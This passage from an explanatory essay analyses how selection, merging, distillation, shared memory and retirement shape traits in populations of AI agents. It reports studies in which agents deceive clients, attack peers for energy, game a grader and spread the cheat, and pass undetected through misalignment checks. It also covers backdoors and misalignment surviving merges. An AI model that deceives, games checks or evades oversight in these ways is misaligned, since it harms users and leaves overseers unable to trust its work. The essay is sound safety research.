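The February version also reports that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when their instructions favour individual gain. The researchers tested this without any copying, by mixing one model's collective and exploitative programs in various proportions and measuring the group's payoff. In the public goods game, a group of only exploitative Claude agents received the lowest possible payoff, while DeepSeek R1, an older model, did well even when all its programs came from the exploitative set. In the common pool, Claude, Gemini and GPT agents scored close to the worst possible outcome unless most of them had collective instructions. The older Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7b did better.

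Part of this difference probably reflects how well each model follows instructions. Mistral's exploitative programs were almost the same as its collective ones. The two sets were about 0.1 standard deviations apart in the public goods game, compared with 1.4 for Claude. So a user who asked Mistral for an exploitative agent mostly didn't get one, which benefited the group. Llama and Mistral also couldn't turn some of their strategies into working code. The researchers kept only the programs that worked, which probably favoured simple ones.

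Newer models weren't worse at everything. Only Claude's collective programs reached the best possible outcome in the common pool at every group size. A more capable model seems to widen the gap between what a group of cooperative agents can achieve and what a group of exploiters can destroy. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because there were just six models and they differ in many ways besides age. The revised version no longer compares newer and older models.

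### Agents that read each other's code

In the public goods game, a program can respond only to what the others have already done. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* lets agents see each other's source code as well. The agents all run on Kimi K2 but have different objectives. One type aims to maximise its payoff, a second aims to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and a third may use deception. In each of ten stages, each player writes a program that plays ten rounds. Players can study their opponent's previous program before writing their next one.

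The researchers put each type's average earnings against each other type into the replicator equation. The result is only a forecast, because they didn't copy any agents or run any generations.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 5. The forecast for this game has two stable end points, where agents are either all cooperative or all deceptive, and the starting mix determines which one the population reaches. Cooperative agents probably survive because reciprocal programs, which repeat the opponent's last move, are easy to write and hard to exploit.

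The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour, and the opponent loses 2 points if the player takes one of the opponent's colour. In the forecast, plain payoff-maximisers take over from any starting mix. All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents, so the payoff-maximisers would eliminate their most profitable opponents.

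The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game, even though they were the only ones that used feints with any frequency. The forecast also assumes that each type's average earnings stay fixed. In the experiment, agents kept rewriting their programs in response to particular opponents, and their earnings could change against a different mix.

### Reproduction without inherited differences

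In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents decide when to make copies. Their simulation follows Sugarscape, a classic model in which agents search a grid for food. Moving costs 2 units of energy, staying put costs 1 and reproducing costs 150. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt describes these actions but sets no goal.

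When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps, with very few deaths. This meets two of the conditions for natural selection, since agents left copies and some left more than others. But all the agents ran on one model and began with identical prompts, so there was no known inherited difference for selection to act on. Some agents reproduced as soon as they had 150 units of energy while others first built up a reserve, and nothing indicates that their offspring inherited these tendencies.

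The often-quoted figure for aggression comes from a separate test without reproduction. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83%. The spread of the published averages implies six trials per condition, so 83% means five of six. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o attacked in only one of six trials.

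Masumori and Ikegami did not let agents based on different models reproduce on the same grid, but these differences between models would matter in such an experiment. An attacker gains its victim's energy and removes a competitor, while an agent that shares gives up energy to help another survive. Under scarcity, the attackers' lineages would probably grow, at least until attackers mostly met each other.

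### Bidders that rewrote themselves

Behaviour can also shift towards what succeeds because individual agents adjust. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract, such as a technology project, in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knows its own true abilities, costs and delivery times. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based only on their public statements, and an auditor with access to the true profiles counts the false claims.

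Each agent reflected on what happened and rewrote its own instructions once, after a session. Nobody copied the winners or removed the losers, so the changes came from each agent's own reflection and not from selection among agents.

When the agents had no instruction about deception, the largest change after the rewrite was in how often they persuaded the client. The six models' win rates rose from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%. The agents were already deceptive before the rewrite, although the abstract describes a drift towards deception. The auditor found at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite and in 90% to 98% afterwards. The share of statements that contained falsehoods rose more clearly, for instance from 52% to 68% for Qwen3-Max.

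Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty when they rewrote their instructions. Several of these agents won often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid. But the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from the Gemini and Kimi agents guided this way, more than from agents without such guidance. The experiment therefore can't show whether a truthful bidder would have lost.

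The paper calls deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. In biology, this means that once nearly everyone uses the strategy, a rare alternative can't spread. Testing the claim would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest ones, and a rule that copies agents according to the contracts they win. How well deception works might also depend on how many deceivers there are, since a client that keeps getting less than it paid for has a reason to start checking.

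### Competing for a few places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents that compete for limited capacity, as cars might compete for charging points. The agents run on six small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters. In every round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If the attempts don't exceed capacity, the agents that tried win and those that held back lose. If they do, the system overloads, and the agents that held back win while those that tried lose.

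The language model's weights never change, and its output serves as a forecast of demand. Each agent has an adjustable disposition to follow the forecast or do the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, agents change this disposition as they play, and in the most sophisticated one they also group with others of similar disposition. Johnson calculated the overload of the two simplest versions mathematically and ran each of the other three 20 times for 500 rounds. The rounds are repeated play rather than generations, and no agent was a copy of a more successful one.

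Sophistication helped when there was room for more than about half the agents and hurt when there was less. The simplest agents overloaded the system least when capacity was scarce. They had an advantage in this comparison, because Johnson set each one's chance of trying for a place to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand matched capacity from the start. Seven such agents overload a single place in about 26% of rounds, while agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5%. The agents that formed groups typically split into two opposing blocs of three and one loner, and a bloc of three that tries together is too large for one or two places.

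With one place, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, even though the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. They can only have won that often by holding back most of the time, so they were not taking too much of the resource.

If an operator copied agents according to their wins here, the restrained type would spread until demand fell below capacity. The others would then start to win, and selection would push the population back towards a mixture. This differs from the public goods game, where a free-rider in a single fixed pool stays ahead of the contributors however common free-riders become.

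### One hundred mathematics agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers led by Davide Paglieri posted *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, as tbreak reports. They had asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a form that a computer can check. The prompt forbade cheating. The agents could talk on a message board or in private, and a shared library automatically stored every proof that the grader accepted.

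According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then discovered a flaw in the grader. Others found that agent's accepted proofs in the library, worked out the method and used it, and within about 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34. Each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first, so the cheating agents used up the problems that honest agents were still working on.

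Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents cheated readily and 5% joined in after hesitating, often because cheating agents kept taking the problems they were trying to solve properly. Another 24% refused and tried to stop the cheating by warning their peers, filing bug reports, proposing repairs or going on strike. The remaining 62% never noticed the cheating. The objectors failed because they could not remove false proofs and nobody was reading their complaints during the run.

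Nobody copied or retired an agent in this run, and all 100 had the same weights, but a method of cheating spread through files that the grader had accepted. The group clearly lost, because 34 problems left the pool without a genuine proof. If the organisers had afterwards copied the agents with the most accepted proofs, they would have favoured those that cheated, and an agent that had stopped proving in protest would have had little chance of being copied. Policing of this kind harms the individual and benefits the group, so it would need its own reward to persist under a copying rule based on proofs.

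Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows in controlled experiments that exposure to cheating can be enough to spread it. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The weights were fixed, and success did not decide which agents continued.

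Warnings from honest agents can reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheating teammate and no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 after two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. This fits the DeepMind run, where false proofs continued to appear in the library as successes while the objectors protested.

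### Why the results differ

Sorting the studies by what changed resolves much of the disagreement. The donor game and the simulation with 512 users passed on strategies or preferences according to success. The code-reading study calculated what copying would do. In the other experiments, agents reproduced without known inherited differences, revised their own behaviour, or picked up a method from their peers. A rise in cheating within half an hour among agents with the same weights shows how fast a method can spread, but not which variants a copying rule would favour.

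Among the studies with copying, the effect of the game's structure is the best supported. In the common pool, the same six models under the same copying rule ended at 73% of the possible welfare in groups of four and 5% in groups of 64. Small groups let selection act between groups, and they also make it easier to respond to a free-rider. A donor that meets a stingy partner can refuse that partner alone, whereas a player in a group of 64 can only stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors too. Information also makes it easier to respond to free-riders. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see back only one step instead of three, cooperation rose less in the Claude populations.

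The choice of model matters as well, since different models produced opposite trends in the donor game under the same rules. But rankings of models don't carry over well between settings. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two studies used different Claude versions and different tasks, and a model may also copy few cheats because it can't get them to work.

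All twelve agents in a donor game ran on the same model, so a generous Claude agent never had to compete with a GPT-4o agent that gave 6%. Vallinder and Hughes note that real populations will more likely be mixed. In the simulation with 512 users, where the models did compete, a combination could spread by exploiting another model's cooperative programs. A company that tests each of its lineages separately could find that each cooperates with its own copies, and still see cooperation fall when they all share one budget.

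## How merging, distillation and shared memory pass traits on

Transmission, the last term of the Price equation, can change a population even if all its members leave the same number of copies. In the donor game, for example, new agents rewrote the advice they inherited. Agents can also pick up traits from agents that are not their parents if the company merges the weights of two agents, trains one on another's outputs, or lets all twenty read the same notes.

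Hintze compares several ways in which a language model can reproduce by what the copy inherits, where variation comes from and what a copy costs. The same comparison works for the company's options:

| Route | What the copy inherits | Where differences enter | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | All the weights, exactly | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Editing the prompt | The weights and most of the prompt | The edit | Copying a file and changing some text |
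| Fine-tuning a copy | The weights as a starting point | The new training data | A training run |
| Distillation | Whatever the parent's outputs convey | Gaps and errors in those outputs | Generating data, then a training run |
| Merging | A mixture of two or more sets of weights | The choice of partner and the mixing ratio | Arithmetic on the weights, plus testing |
| Shared memory or skill library | Text or code that any agent can read | What agents write and what others look up | Almost nothing |

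If the company only copied files, selection could still act on the existing variants, but it would stop once only one was left. Merging, distillation and shared memory keep producing differences. Some of these routes also pass on what an agent has learned during its work, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population with fixed inherited behaviour can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best variant starts rare, because that variant's descendants have to multiply first. Inherited learning removes the wait, since every lineage can improve by itself, but it can also pass on the wrong lesson. When an evaluator in the model has the wrong target, agents that try out more variants of themselves reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

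### Random changes to the weights

Hintze also tested what happens when a model passes on its weights with random errors. Each model was a tiny network, with 10,761 weights, that wrote a program. The program copied the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as the offspring. The program also contained a controller for the falling-block task, and models with better controllers left more offspring.

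Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor handled 50% of the trials correctly, and the surviving models averaged only 57% to 60%. About 70% of the program was code for copying, so most mutations that changed the program damaged the model's ability to reproduce. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

Twelve populations at that rate stopped mutating instead. In each, nearly every working model had come to write a "#" into the line that altered the weights, which commented out the rest of the line. These models copied themselves perfectly and outcompeted the others because none of their offspring carried a fatal error. Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 populations under that rule died out.

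Developers usually change weights through training, which adjusts them to improve performance rather than at random, so the failure to improve probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuned copies. Hintze suggests that a model could avoid the problem by copying its weights and fine-tuning the copy on a set of texts that it also inherits and varies, but he did not test this.

### A model that teaches its successor

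In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Hintze used distillation to test whether a real language model could reproduce without copying its weights. The teacher, or parent, was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The student, or child, had the same architecture but started with random weights. It learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token in text that the parent had generated.

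After 2 billion tokens, the child had regained about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. It did much better at learning the genome, the short program for making another child, and most of the genomes it produced for its own offspring worked. Its losses were not random, since it kept more of the facts its parent was surest of and agreed with the parent less on text unlike the parent's own writing. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only one generation.

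The child took about two days to make on an H200, a data-centre chip, or three on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a better child would need 10 billion tokens and 10 to 16 days. Making 100 of them would take one consumer card roughly four and a half years, which is impractical for a hobbyist, but a hundred cards could make them in a little over two weeks. Developers also usually distil into a student that has already been trained, so they don't have to teach it everything again.

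Distillation may lose safety training as well as knowledge. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 openly available models and concludes that distillation may systematically weaken safety alignment, though the models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

### How merging works

*Merging* combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. Suppose two agents started from a checkpoint with two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning changed agent A's weights to 1.4 and 2.0, and agent B's to 1.0 and 1.5.

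Averaging the two agents gives 1.2 and 1.75, so the merged model keeps half of each change. The engineers could instead subtract the checkpoint from each agent and add both differences, called *task vectors*, to the checkpoint. The task vectors are (+0.4, 0) for A and (0, −0.5) for B, so the merged model has weights 1.4 and 1.5 and keeps both changes in full. This works well here because the two agents changed different weights. If B had lowered the first weight by 0.4, the two changes to that weight would have cancelled out.

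Merging works best between models with a common ancestor. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a different order. If the first unit responds to Python and the second to JavaScript in one network, and the reverse is true in the other, averaging produces two units that respond weakly to both. Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint mostly keep the same order. According to *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), averaging relies on performance staying good along the straight path between the two sets of weights, and it tends to fail once the models have drifted far apart.

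Models with a common ancestor do not always merge well. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 image classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. Many merges did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Only some pairs improved on both, and in those pairs fine-tuning had moved the weights in similar directions.

Averaging also reduces variation. If the company replaced all its agents with averages of randomly chosen pairs, the variance of each weight would roughly halve every round. After five rounds only about 3% of it would be left, so selection would have little variation to act on.

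### Models that compete before they merge

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, address this loss of variation by making models compete for training questions. In their method, developed at the company Sakana AI, the models that answer a question correctly split a fixed amount of fitness equally. If each question is worth one unit, fourteen models that solve the same question get 1/14 of a unit each, while a model that is the only one to solve another question gets the whole unit. A model with a rare ability can therefore survive even if its total score is mediocre.

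The program draws one parent according to this shared fitness. It then favours a partner that succeeds where the first parent fails, especially on questions that few models can answer. It cuts both parents' lists of weights at the same random point and mixes the parts before and after the cut in opposite proportions. The child enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

In one test, Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a model trained to act as an agent, including on a web-shopping task. Both came from Llama 2, an open model by Meta. The scores below for the merging methods are averages over three runs:

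| | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | 74.2 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Agent model | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merging with competition | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| One optimised mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The merged model had the best average, but it lost nearly half of the mathematics model's score. Its lead over the ordinary genetic algorithm, which had no competition for questions, was only 3.4 points. Competition more clearly helped preserve diversity. The ordinary algorithm's archive collapsed onto nearly identical models, while the archive with competition kept models that together could solve most of the training questions. Choosing complementary partners added only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs. In a separate test on handwritten digits, weaker competition brought faster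 progress at first but worse final results.

In this shared pool, a variant loses its advantage as it becomes more common, unlike a free-rider in the public goods game. But the method protects any rare answer that the grader accepts, so a model that tricked the grader on a question no other model could solve would collect all the fitness for that question.

Abrantes and colleagues also suspect that models which evolve together will stay easy to merge, because a model that drifted too far from the rest would leave no working offspring and die out. If so, selection also favours compatibility with other models, regardless of their other behaviour, but nobody has tested this yet.

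### Whether unsafe traits survive merging

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. They proposed generating examples of safe behaviour and using them to choose how to combine the models. Later work shows that the result depends heavily on the other model in the merge.

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) used models fine-tuned on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Both kinds also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect known as *emergent misalignment*. When a medical and a financial model were merged in equal parts, the result kept 92% to 95% of this misalignment. An equal merge of a medical model and a harmless one kept 1% or less.

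Merging two lineages can preserve a trait that both carry, even if they acquired it through different training. Merging with a lineage that lacks the trait usually dilutes it, and the behaviour can shrink much more than the weight changes behind it. An even merge kept half of each weight change but almost none of the broader misalignment.

Bad advice in the original subject lasted longer than broader misalignment. When the harmless model made up 40% of the mixture, one merged model kept 37% of its harmful medical behaviour but only 10% of its broader misalignment. An engineer who tested it with general questions could wrongly conclude that merging had removed the problem. Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless changes to the same size as the harmful ones. Without this adjustment, one strongly aligned partner removed both kinds of harm at just 10% of the mixture. All these tests merged *low-rank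 adapters*, small sets of added weights that developers train without changing the original model, so merging whole models may give different results.

Developers can use dilution deliberately. *Lethe* (2025) weakens a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, by merging the affected model with a clean one. But *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) notes earlier work on backdoors that appear only after merging, so testing each parent separately is not enough.

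Dilution can weaken safe behaviour as well. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), mixing instruction-tuned models with their base models lowered their scores on a test of toxic text. Merging models with two different safety skills can also lose most of one of them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small model to grade how harmful medical prompts were and another to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77% of prompts correctly, and the second refused 88% of attacks. They merged the two in equal parts by four methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly.

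The refusal training had used about 29 times as much data as the grading training and changed the weights four to five times as much, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data. Grading accuracy still reached only 20% at best, and the one method that reached 20% lost most of the refusals. The size of the weight changes therefore seems to explain part of the result. In an even merge, a trait from a long training run could crowd out a more useful trait from a short one.

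### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from training data unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student may then answer "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

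The effect is strongest when the teacher and student come from the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen model that favored cats generated a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, another copy of that model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none before training.

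Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. Two copies respond similarly to the same small change in their weights, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes more specifically that the student learns to shift its internal activity in a direction that reproduces the teacher's bias.

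A student model is more likely to pick up a teacher's trait when the two share starting weights, but it can also do so when they don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students and counted how many preferred the teacher's favored animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two shared only their starting weights and had seen the training data in a different order, 47% met it, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the starting weights and the order differed, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

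Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the prompt and the size of the low-rank adapter, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Wolves came up in 50% of one student's answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% without a system prompt, close to the original model's 9%. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so it can't be only a product of adapters.

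Distillation can also pass on more useful and more worrying traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, they altered a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text, while the letter-counting student learned from text alone.

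*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. Distillation can therefore introduce a new variant of a trait while passing it on.

### Spread between lineages

If the company trained a new agent on the winning agent's bug fixes, the new agent could inherit other traits along with the way of fixing bugs. The engineers might miss such a trait even if they checked every fix, because it might not show in any of them. The risk would be greatest if both agents descended from the same model, as all twenty of the company's agents do.

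Shared memory is faster and needs no common ancestor, since any agent that can follow a note can use it. The mathematics agents at DeepMind passed on their method of cheating this way within half an hour. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that restarting an ordinary agent clears whatever misled it during a session, while an agent with lasting memory can carry the mistake into later sessions and share it with other agents. A harmful tool may also stay in a shared library because agents find it useful. Notes have an advantage over weights because engineers can read and delete them.

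Transmission between lineages can spread a trait that selection works against. Suppose two of the company's twenty agents have a note to skip the shared checks, and the engineers dislike the result and copy these agents half as often. The two agents leave one copy in total, and the other eighteen leave nineteen. Selection has cut the share of agents with the note from 10% to 5%. If two of the nineteen other copies then pick up the note from the shared memory, three agents have it, or 15%. In the Price equation, the covariance is −5 percentage points and the transmission term is +10, for a total of +5.

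The note spreads even though its carriers leave fewer copies than other agents. It would hold steady if just one of the nineteen picked it up, so even strong selection against a trait can fail when agents share memory. Good habits could spread through the pool in the same way, without making their carriers more successful.

Merging can also let a trait outlive its lineage, if the engineers merge one of the last agents of a failing lineage into the best agent. A family tree that recorded only copying would show that the lineage had died out. To trace its traits, the engineers would also need records of the merges, the training data and the notes each agent had read.

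## How retirement and restoration shape what survives

Merging can save a trait from a failing lineage, but most of what a retired agent carried disappears with it. Removal therefore selects among agents too, as strongly as copying does. In the earlier example with bug fixes, copying the top five agents and retiring the bottom five raised the parents' average by 6 fixes a week. If the company retired the bottom five but replaced them with copies of agents picked at random from all twenty, the average would rise by 3. It would also rise by 3 if the company copied the top five and retired five of the original agents at random.

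In the Moran process, too, a variant that is R times as likely as others to leave a copy has exactly the same chance of taking over as one that is 1/R times as likely to lose its place. An engineer who watches only which agents the script copies could therefore miss a variant that spreads because it is hard to shut down, for instance because other agents depend on its private notes.

### Four ways to retire an agent

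Random retirement does not select for or against any trait. Copying may still do so, but a good new variant is as likely to be retired as a bad one.

Retiring the lowest scorers favours whatever raises the score, including luck if each agent keeps its score from a single test. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) compared this rule with retirement by age. The program in the study evolved designs for neural networks that classify images, and in the main runs it kept 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, trained a new network using a slightly changed version of the most accurate one's design, and removed the oldest network in the population. The usual alternative is to remove the least accurate of the 25. In smaller experiments with various population and sample sizes, removing the oldest tended to give better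 results.

Suppose one design scores 60 every time, while another scores 50 in 99 training runs out of 100 and 90 in the remaining one. If the program removes low scorers, a network that once scored 90 stays for the whole experiment. Nearly all its offspring score 50, but occasionally one scores 90 and also stays, so the population slowly fills with lucky runs of the worse design. If the program instead removes the oldest of 100 networks, the lucky one lasts 100 cycles and leaves about 22 offspring, with an 80% chance that none of them scores 90. Under retirement by age, a design can last only if it trains well repeatedly. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, then built an artificial problem in which noisy scores were the only difficulty. Retirement by age did better there too.

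The company rescores its agents every Friday, so one lucky week doesn't protect an agent for long. If the company ranked agents by a benchmark they took only once, a lucky score would keep protecting an agent.

Retiring agents by age also creates a bias, because a lineage survives only if its agents are copied before they retire, and being copied early helps. In experiments by Real and colleagues, evolved networks needed less computation than equally accurate ones found by reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that networks that trained quickly had offspring sooner, but they didn't test this.

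Retiring agents that fail a check treats all passing agents the same. It creates no pressure to do better than the check requires, and it favours anything that helps an agent pass.

### When a check misses some agents

Suppose a larger company has 100 agents, of which 70 are contributors and 30 are self-serving. The self-serving agents belong to two variants that do equal damage. A weekly check catches 80% of the agents of one variant and none of the other. The company retires the agents that fail and fills their places with copies of the rest, and a self-serving agent that passes leaves 10% more copies than a contributor. The expected numbers are:

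| Week | Contributors | Self-serving, visible to the check | Self-serving, invisible to it | Failures at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 82.0 | 5.2 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 84.3 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 81.3 | 0 | 18.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 51.0 | 0 | 49.0 | 0 |

The number of self-serving agents nearly halves in two weeks. Then the failures stop, which looks like success, but a variant that the check cannot detect keeps growing. The check removed that variant's competitors, and no agent learned to hide. The check was still worth having, because without it self-serving agents would hold 53% of the places after ten weeks instead of 27%.

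How much a passed check means also depends on where the replacements come from. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which developers have many ideas for training a model, but only 10% of them produce an aligned one. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If they discard each model that fails and start again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass. If they instead train a model until it passes, the chance is probably still about 10%. In the post's set-up, a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass, so training would find that change first.

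Copied agents fall somewhere between these cases. If the company replaces failures with edited copies of agents that passed, the copies inherit whatever helped their parents pass, so repeating the test raises the aligned share less. A second test would raise that share from 50% to 90% if errors were independent, but would leave it at 50% if the same misaligned variants passed every time.

The post's figures are favourable. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, discarding failures raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. One commenter added that training ideas may all work or all fail together, in which case trying another helps little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, also disputes the sharp line between tests for training and tests for checking. Ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment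 to some extent, so developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and the ones they hold back determine how well they can still tell whether a model is aligned.

### Selection through restoration

After a large failure, someone has to decide which agents to bring back, and that decision affects which agents survive, just as retirement does. Lo and Zhao built a model to find out when such decisions would favour AI that benefits people.

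An individual in the model, called an *instance*, is the amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference AI model. A larger AI model counts as several instances. A *lineage* is a set of instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one model family. A *generation* is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes from a few months to a year.

Each instance is either *self-directed* or *aligned*. A self-directed instance spends everything it earns on replication and leaves m copies. An aligned instance makes a fraction c fewer copies so that it can provide a service to people, for example in public health. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

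With probability p, a generation brings a failure that strikes every instance in a lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights or a loss of power. An instance can then leave u copies by its own means, and h more if people restore it. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The value of s measures how accurately they target their help, and at s = 0.5 they make no distinction. The average numbers of copies are:

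| | After a common failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | sh + u | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)h + u | m |

Because a lineage's size multiplies from one generation to the next, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its growth factor:

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)h + u + f(2s − 1)h] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The lineage with the highest G eventually outnumbers the rest.

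A mixture of the two behaviours can have the highest G. Suppose a failure comes once in 50 generations (p = 0.02), alignment reduces an instance's copies by 10% (c = 0.10), targeting is perfect, h is 1, and instances can't restore themselves. A purely self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A purely aligned lineage survives the failure intact but grows 10% less in every normal generation. A lineage with 20% aligned instances loses 80% of its members in the failure but grows only 2% less in each normal generation. After 49 normal generations and one failure, it is 13 times as large as a purely aligned lineage that started at the same size.

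The value of f with the highest growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(u/h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if targeting is more accurate than

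s = [(1 − p)c(1 + u/h) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p],

and only if self-restoration, relative to human restoration, stays below

u/h = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, people must choose correctly more than 85.5% of the time for alignment to survive, even if instances can't restore themselves. If people always choose correctly, alignment still disappears once u/h reaches about 0.20. At that point, a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, so it no longer gains anything by helping them.

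Lineages could cross that line by putting resources into their own backups. In the model, selection switches abruptly from favoring helping people to favoring self-reliance once backups give more protection than helping does for the same resources. Growth alone could also take lineages across the line if people can restore only a fixed number of instances, because each new instance then leaves less restoration capacity for the others.

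Selection may favour some alignment but too little to keep people from declining as AI comes to dominate. If self-directed activity does half as much harm as aligned activity does good, at least a third of all activity must be aligned to prevent that decline, but in the worked case selection leaves only a fifth aligned.

### Why general benefits are not enough

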